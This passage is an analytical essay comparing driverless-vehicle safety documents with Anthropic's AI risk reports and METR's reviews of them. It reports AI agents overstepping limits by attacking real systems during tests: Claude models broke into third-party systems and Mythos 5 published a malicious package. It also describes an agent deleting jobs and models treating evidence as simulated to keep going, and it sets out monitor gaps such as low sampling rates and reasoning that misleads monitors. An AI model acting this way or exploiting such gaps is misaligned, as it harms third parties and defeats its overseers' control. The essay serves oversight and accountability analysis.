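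The other two steps had problems that a better survey would not fix. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this or compared the evidence from different fields. METR was also unsure whether the third step was true. AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans only chose the overall direction. Research would then not be fully automated, but it could still become fast enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described.

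METR graded problems by severity. A "significant" issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "critical" one would make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It found several significant issues and no critical ones. Those grades depended partly on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that without that evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

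That outside evidence is strong, but much of it came only after Anthropic released the model. It is less useful for deciding whether to release the next model, which nobody outside the company will have used yet.

### What changed between the two versions

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The first assessed the risk report as it stood, and the second took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response.

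The more serious correction was to Anthropic's statement that none of the survey participants thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR (2026) described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 participants answered "unlikely", some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly. The other correction added the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the survey's question about modest improvements to the model's tools.

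METR removed both issues from the second version and advised people to read the first. Neither correction addressed its larger objections to the survey and the argument. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested neutral wording, a larger sample and more possible early indicators of acceleration, such as gains in computing efficiency over time. These changes seem easy compared with building a new set of research tests.

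Anthropic had the right to veto the review entirely because, METR said, the process was still a pilot. Anthropic did not redact anything. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less worrying because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

### The sabotage report and its redactions

Before reviewing the argument on automated R&D, METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had presented its evidence mostly clearly, but that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad behaviour, partly because a model may act differently if it recognises a test. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

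METR still agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and it made a similar point about automated R&D.

METR read the sabotage report unredacted, whereas the public version had five redacted passages. Anthropic had tried a similar arrangement the year before with its pilot risk report. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would make misuse easier, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It showed the redacted text to METR and to an internal team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This lets the public learn whether a redaction is reasonable without seeing the redacted text.

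Besides redacted passages, readers cannot see the material that a report summarises or leaves out. In the section on automated R&D, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redaction, but it relied heavily on material that it had summarised or left out. METR learned about the survey's title, its leading wording and the missing answer only because Anthropic shared them privately. Unlike a visible redaction, a summary can omit an awkward detail without readers noticing that anything is missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this material.

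### When Anthropic must seek outside review

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. If only one of these conditions holds, Anthropic may choose to ask for a review.

Anthropic defines its models as highly capable if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would also qualify if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

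Doubling the rate of AI progress would more than double a year's gains, because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, equivalent to using 9 × 9, or 81, times as much. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen.

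The second comparison can prevent the definition from applying even when AI is doing much of the work. Suppose progress without AI's help slowed to a threefold gain per year, and AI brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic explained in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, because the trend might continue at the same pace. That makes sense for a definition meant to identify runaway progress, but it is less convincing as a condition for outside review, since a company whose models do half of its research has good reason to want that review.

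The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions are met. It also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff.

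A review requested by the Trust may be private. For public reviews, Anthropic says it will not restrict what reviewers publish, except for confidential information. METR's reviews lacked that protection because Anthropic kept its veto.

Otherwise, the final decision is internal. Anthropic's experts write the risk report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy. These employees could notice an error that an outside reviewer would miss, though they may have a financial interest in the company's success.

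### The August 2026 report

Anthropic can also publish an analysis of a single model between its regular risk reports. In April it issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that METR's review of the automated R&D section did not cover. Three days later it clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring, not the whole system. A careful reader might have noticed that the original wording was ambiguous, but only Anthropic could have known what its testers had done.

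Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report on 14 August. It covered the situation as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, thezvi (2026) remarked that a month had come to seem a long delay. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review, and suggested that the trust request one next time.

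The most widely reported change was in the risk rating for misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised this rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that it did not plan to release and that appeared more powerful than its best released model.

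*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the 186-page report, described the higher rating as a precaution. Anthropic acknowledged that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". The cautious choice was sensible, but it means the rating does not follow directly from the argument, so a reviewer could find a serious flaw in the argument without giving Anthropic a clear reason to change the rating.

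According to the same commentary, the risk rating for novel weapons was still "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the rating for known weapons had worsened but not risen above "low". The commentary said the rating for automated R&D had stayed at "low", although Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February. It added that Anthropic seemed less sure of its conclusion on automated R&D because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests.

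### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered the right threats.

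The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive problem that nobody has discovered. Anthropic supports it with four subclaims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each subclaim supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so Anthropic has to combine them to reach "very unlikely".

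Whether they do depends on how independent they are. In a hypothetical example, someone initially puts the chance of a hidden problem at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If four independent pieces of evidence each cut the odds to a third, the odds fall to 1 to 729, a chance of about 0.14%. But if all four would be wrong for the same reason, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds fall only to 1 to 27, a chance of about 3.6%. Models' ability to recognise tests could be such a shared weakness, since similar tests might have given false reassurance about both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

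The report also includes about two pages in which Claude reviews the assessment. The review may have caught some errors, but it is not an independent opinion.

### Safeguard failures that Anthropic disclosed

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that most coverage had overlooked the most serious disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them.

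Anthropic published the February risk report in the middle of those eleven months. The report listed the classifiers among the main safeguards against known weapons and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Anthropic did not realise that the classifiers were off for a large group of users. METR did not review the two sections on weapons. Even if it had, it would probably have missed the problem unless it had access to Anthropic's systems or, by luck, asked exactly the right question.

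The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off logging of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations it had kept. The search flagged 62 conversations that were not part of authorised safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Anthropic also argued that anyone seeking serious help with a biological weapon would need repeated conversations over several weeks. This is only partly reassuring, because 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,700 each, so some contractors evidently had plenty of opportunity to get such help. Most were presumably doing work unrelated to weapons, and the search found no sign that anyone had used that opportunity.

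In April 2026, workers at data-labelling firms used a flaw to get a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic said it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody got the model weights.

In another case, an AI agent inside Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody recorded what the agent was doing. Staff discovered the deletion when they noticed that jobs were missing, rather than by observing the agent's behaviour.

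The cybersecurity blogger thought these incident accounts were the useful part of the document and the risk ratings the least interesting. That seems right for a reader who wants to check the company's claims, because a former contractor could dispute Anthropic's account of who had access to what, while it is hard to prove that a risk is not "low". However, Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls it listed for protecting its model weights, without saying which six.

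### METR's October review

METR published its review of the August report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR's reviewers that spring had also received supplementary material and answers to their questions. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

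As in the spring, METR accepted the rating but not all of the reasoning. This might mean Anthropic's judgement is better than its written arguments. It might also mean that METR's reviewers, who know the same models and read much of the same research, miss some of the same problems Anthropic does.

Anthropic could still veto the review. In the spring, METR had said it wanted to move towards letting Anthropic redact sensitive information but not block a whole review. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had made no redactions and that METR had changed none of its conclusions, and said they expected different terms in future. Anthropic had by then announced greater access for independent evaluators, but METR had agreed to this review before the announcement.

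The review came 97 days after the date the risk report applied to. That was too late to influence a decision about the models the report covered, but Anthropic could still use the criticisms in its next report, which is due between November 2026 and February 2027.

### An assessment across four developers

METR has also written a risk report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

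The pilot focused on "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without their developer's knowledge or control. A system card for a model's public release may barely cover this risk, because it can arise before release or with a model the company never sells. Readers can also compare four companies more fairly if one outside organisation examines them all over the same month than if each company chooses its own questions and dates.

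METR reported that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers cannot verify this, but the assurance comes from METR, not from the companies it assessed. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so it does not cover models and safeguards the four companies have introduced since.

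## Vehicle documents and AI risk reports compared

Vehicle companies and AI developers write about different risks, so comparing their documents requires more general questions than those METR asked the four AI developers. The six questions in this table could be asked of any company that argues its own product is safe.

| Question | Typical VSSA | Waymo's papers | Aurora's framework | Anthropic's risk reports |
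|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone show the claim to be false? | A few factual statements | Only in extreme cases, without Waymo's targets | Some detailed claims, but not the top one | Statements about tests and safeguards, but not the risk ratings |
| Does the company publish the evidence? | Almost none | Crash data and some test results, but not whether a release met its targets | No | Much of it, with redactions |
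| Did it publish an acceptance threshold before the result? | No | No | No | For some capabilities, but not for overall risk |
| Has an outsider read the full version and published a judgement? | No | No | Partly | For some sections |
| Can readers check it against later events? | Rarely | Crash rates, but not forecasts | Rarely | Only if someone discloses the events |
| What follows if it is false? | Nothing specific to the VSSA | Nothing specific to the papers | Nothing specific to the framework | A possible fine in California |

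Several of these answers are open to dispute.

### Claims, thresholds and outside readers

Waymo claims that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Most people would call that claim false if its cars crashed far more often than human drivers do. Whether a less extreme crash rate would also make it false depends on Waymo's internal targets, which it keeps private. Aurora's top claim has a similar weakness because Aurora attaches no number to "acceptably safe". Many of the claims underneath could turn out false, but Aurora shares only the top four levels of claims, on a web page updated in January 2023.

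Anthropic's ratings are no easier to test, since nobody can observe that a risk is "very low". Its statements about particular safeguards are easier to test. In February it relied on filters that block help with biological weapons, and in August it disclosed that they had not been running on its contractors' conversations, so a reader can identify the exact statement that was wrong.

Anthropic also publishes more of the evidence behind its argument than the vehicle companies do, including test scores and the results of its weapons-planning trial. There are still large gaps in what it publishes. The contents page of its February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers do not learn its subject. Waymo publishes a long record of how its product performed in ordinary use, in a form that readers can partly match against federal data, and Anthropic has no equivalent.

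The answer about thresholds is the most debatable. Anthropic's July 2026 definition of "highly capable" models depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is just below double, but the interval includes values well above it. METR's measure is not identical to the one in Anthropic's definition, but Anthropic published its threshold before METR published the estimate, so readers would notice if Anthropic now changed the threshold.

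Nothing similar exists for the overall decision to keep developing AI. In February Anthropic wrote that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because remaining a leading AI company lets it do beneficial things. It gave no figures for the costs or the benefits, so two people could accept every fact in the report and still disagree about whether Anthropic passed.

Think tanks have published opinions on voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs), but they saw only the summaries. Waymo's auditors saw internal documents, but readers saw only Waymo's announcement of the result. Edge Case's published conclusion about Aurora is rated "partly" because the firm examined only a sample of claims.

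METR's published reviews of Anthropic's work are more informative than any of those audits because they include criticism. But METR reviewed only one section of each company-wide report, and no outsider has published a comparable review of the sections on weapons. METR's terms of access have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

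### How many miles without a death

A vehicle company can eventually replace some of its safety argument with a count of deaths over the miles its fleet has driven. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without killing anyone is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3, so a fleet with no deaths in n miles has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its death rate. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one death.

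NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 273 million miles. This table applies the same formula to the mileages three companies have reported. It assumes no deaths, whether or not any occurred, and shows what each distance could then establish.

| Miles driven | Upper bound, in deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate |
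|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Gatik, January 2026) | 30,000 | About 27,000 times as high |
| 440,000 (Aurora, June 2026) | 682 | About 620 times as high |
| 127 million (Waymo, September 2025) | 2.4 | About twice as high |
| 273 million | 1.1 | Equal |

Even if Waymo's 127 million miles had involved no deaths, that would not have been enough to show that its vehicles have a lower death rate than ordinary drivers. At the 2025 rate, ordinary drivers would cover that distance without a death about a quarter of the time.

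The required distance also grows as people drive more safely. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, it is 252 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the distance to 303 million miles, although one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. NHTSA counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and some crashes kill several people, so a company that counted fatal crashes would need somewhat more miles.

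A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, so failing this test does not show that a fleet is dangerous. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about 74% of the time. If one person died, the bound would rise to about 4.74/n, and the company would need 431 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

Companies can get useful evidence sooner than that, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Waymo's 2023 study used a rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. A fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 1.1 million miles without an injury crash, though this would leave open how it handles the rarer situations that kill people.

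The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Waymo changes its software regularly, and old miles are good evidence about a new release only if the release drives at least as well. A company could reach 273 million miles mainly with software it no longer uses.

### Why catastrophes have no mileage

Anthropic has published a figure somewhat like a vehicle developer's mileage figure. In September 2026 it reported a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases in which Claude had attacked outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found four incidents that it already knew about and nothing else as severe.

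If each transcript counted as a mile, 481 million transcripts without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of about one catastrophe per 160 million transcripts, or three in the next 481 million. A bound of three deaths in 273 million miles is useful to a vehicle company because human drivers kill about as many people over that distance and society accepts it, but nobody has agreed to accept three catastrophes.

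Incident rates per transcript are also hard to compare, because test conditions differ. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, allowing internet access and removing the normal safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ten of those runs, or about one in 12, led to unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Each rate is correct for its own test, but neither is a general rate at which AI agents attack third parties.

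Some of the harms Anthropic worries about would be impossible to count even after they happened. In February it wrote that it was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later catastrophe by 50% or more. If a model altered the results of a safety experiment in 2026, and that made a disaster in 2030 more likely, there would be no visible event in 2026 to count, as there is when a vehicle crashes.

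A truck company that lacks evidence about rain can also remove rain from its operational design domain. An AI developer cannot narrow the use of a general-purpose model as easily, because the same model may write speeches and debug a power company's software. The closest equivalent is to restrict who can use the model and for which topics. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, and sells the same underlying model more widely as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block more requests. These limits help, but people try to get around the filters, a problem the truck company does not face when it excludes rain.

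An AI developer also has a reason for secrecy that a truck developer doesn't, because a model could learn from a published risk report how to avoid detection. According to the same commentary, Anthropic omitted some weaknesses in its monitoring from the August report, partly to keep them out of data that might train future models.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during several cybersecurity tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they allow a limited check on what developers had written about their models.

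| Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. | Anthropic, on 9 September, after finding it in August |
| From April, three other Claude models attacked real systems in separate incidents. | Anthropic, on 30 July, a week after it began searching its records |
| In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. | Hugging Face reported the break-in, and OpenAI then disclosed that its agents were probably responsible |
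| In July, during AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. | AISI, on 4 August |

The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's own incidents. In each test, Claude was told to find secret information on a target machine and that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

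Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. Its system cards described a model that searched for users' credentials and another that found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. In September Anthropic called the underlying problems recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It did not consider these problems a new kind of failure.

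However, Anthropic had never tested a model in a situation that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and offered no permitted way to finish the task. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect problems this severe.

The February risk report was not much closer. Anthropic described eight ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or escaping to run independently. But it defined sabotage in relation to the organisation where a model works, and that definition poorly fits a model attacking an unrelated company while trying to finish its assigned test. Offensive hacking was not one of Anthropic's four threats in August either, although hacking incidents were the main reason it raised its rating for misaligned models.

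In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems before Anthropic published its February reports, which rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. METR (2026) read the separate sabotage report without redactions, but reading a full report cannot reveal an incident that its writers don't know about. The released model differed from the early version, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that the incident was no worse than the others. It still seems relevant to a report on how the released model behaves.

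In its pilot on rogue deployment, METR had come closer to anticipating the general problem, but the pilot's assessment period ended in mid-March, before most of the incidents.

The incidents also exposed weaknesses in a safeguard that Anthropic described in August. Anthropic uses one AI model to review samples of its other models' actions, and it later tested this monitor on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

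According to the August commentary, Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the hacking incidents occurred. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 actions, each sampled independently at that rate, if the monitor could flag ten of the actions as harmful, the chance of sampling at least one of those ten would be about 2%. If it could flag 500, the chance would be about 63%. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the sampling rate, the failed test and the fact that its coverage had gaps.

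Anthropic was slower to find the incidents. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs. He also cited OpenAI's report that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but that nobody had escalated it.

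A week after Casar's letter, Anthropic published the transcript of the malicious package incident so that others could examine it. It also retracted part of its July account, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. Cruise knew about its failure within hours but withheld the worst part from regulators, whereas Anthropic took months to notice its incidents but then disclosed a good deal that made it look bad. A developer needs to notice failures quickly and disclose them candidly.

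Outsiders also contributed evidence. In its September analysis of the malicious package, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI, examining the July attack, found that the model kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the July attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's September finding and AISI's finding concern different incidents, so both may be right, but someone who read only the September analysis would probably have been too optimistic.

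### What the law requires of AI developers

Federal law lets NHTSA order a recall whether or not a company has published anything about safety. AI developers in the United States face no general equivalent of this recall power, and the new state AI laws mostly concern disclosure.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote in February that it would meet its SB 53 duties through documents separate from its risk reports, but the ban on false or misleading statements would presumably cover those reports too.

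SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption might cover what Anthropic wrote in February about its filters, since Anthropic did not know they were off for contractors. A court could still ask whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to have checked the filters in nine months. US carmakers face much the same question when they certify a vehicle.

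SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrower than NHTSA's crash-reporting order for vehicle companies. As enacted in 2025, the California law requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The agent incidents apparently injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight in the four it analysed. Anthropic may therefore not have had to report under SB 53 that a model broke into a security firm's database, whereas the operator of a driverless car that hits a cyclist must tell NHTSA within five days. California also keeps individual incident reports confidential, while NHTSA publishes most of what it receives.

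New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with broadly similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires official approval of a model before release. That puts AI developers in much the same position as a company that installs an automated driving system in an ordinary car.

SB 53 requires AI developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. California passed further laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The experience with driverless vehicles suggests that the value of these audits will depend on whether the auditor chooses which claims to examine and sees the underlying records, and whether the public learns what the auditor criticised. An audit that produced only a favourable announcement would tell readers little more than Waymo's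 and Gatik's audits have.

The European Union goes further. Developers sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models. Officials can ask for more information, seek fines, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. An official reads the argument, as in the British offshore system, but the developer does not need that official's acceptance before releasing a model. The public may see only a summary of the report.

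The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promise in court. The accord has roughly the legal force of a VSSA. If Congress passed H.R. 7390, federal law would require developers of driverless vehicles to write safety cases, while AI developers would still be working under the accord.

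### Borrowing the term "safety case"

Some safety engineers object that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the methods behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise this objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, writing from the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record does not support using safety cases for AI if developers drop the techniques those industries used.

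Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. An aircraft engineer builds a safety case from the start of design until the aircraft leaves service, and records which dangers the design removed and which it only reduced. In much of the AI literature, the work starts when a model is finished and consists of checking whether anyone can find something wrong with it. They note that aircraft are not safe to fly merely because test flights didn't crash, and they warn of "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision that managers have already made.

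They also found errors in how AI researchers build arguments. One template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of an argument that a model cannot cause harm by scheming (secretly working against its developer) unless it understands its situation and can act stealthily. Safety engineers would normally list the possible harms, then work out what each requires. The argument instead started with the two abilities and did not show that every route to harm needs them.

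In the four agent incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic's August argument about misaligned models opens with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but that offers little protection against a model that does damage openly. A list that began with harms might have included "the model breaks into a stranger's computer", whatever the model's reasons and however visibly it acted. Waymo's method begins with hazards in this way, which is one of the clearest advantages of the vehicle documents.

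The objection applies less well to other parts of Anthropic's work. Feakins and colleagues mostly criticise research papers and templates, while Anthropic calls its documents risk reports. In February Anthropic also discussed how training might encourage bad behaviour, so it did not treat the finished model as its only evidence. Some of the engineers' tools would also be hard to transfer to AI. British regulators ask operators to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test that is hard to apply to even a tiny chance of human extinction. Feakins and colleagues recognise this difficulty and expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

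Anthropic's defence is that developers have to start somewhere. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described that first report as "practice" for obligations that might come later, and published it with an internal review and one by METR. Since then Anthropic has corrected its account of the employee survey after METR's criticism, added tests based on the agent incidents and given METR much wider access. It would probably have learned less by waiting for a perfect method. Feakins and colleagues also call the AI literature valuable and suggest practical next steps, such as logging every known hazard and naming a person who accepts each remaining risk.

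The history of the VSSA suggests that practice alone does little to improve safety documents. NHTSA has not graded VSSAs in nine years, and a typical one is still about as hard to check as it was in 2017. Anthropic has done better so far because METR publishes specific criticisms of its reports and Anthropic has to write another within six months. But Anthropic released its models while it was still learning to write these reports, whereas a British offshore operator has to get its safety case right before it starts operating.
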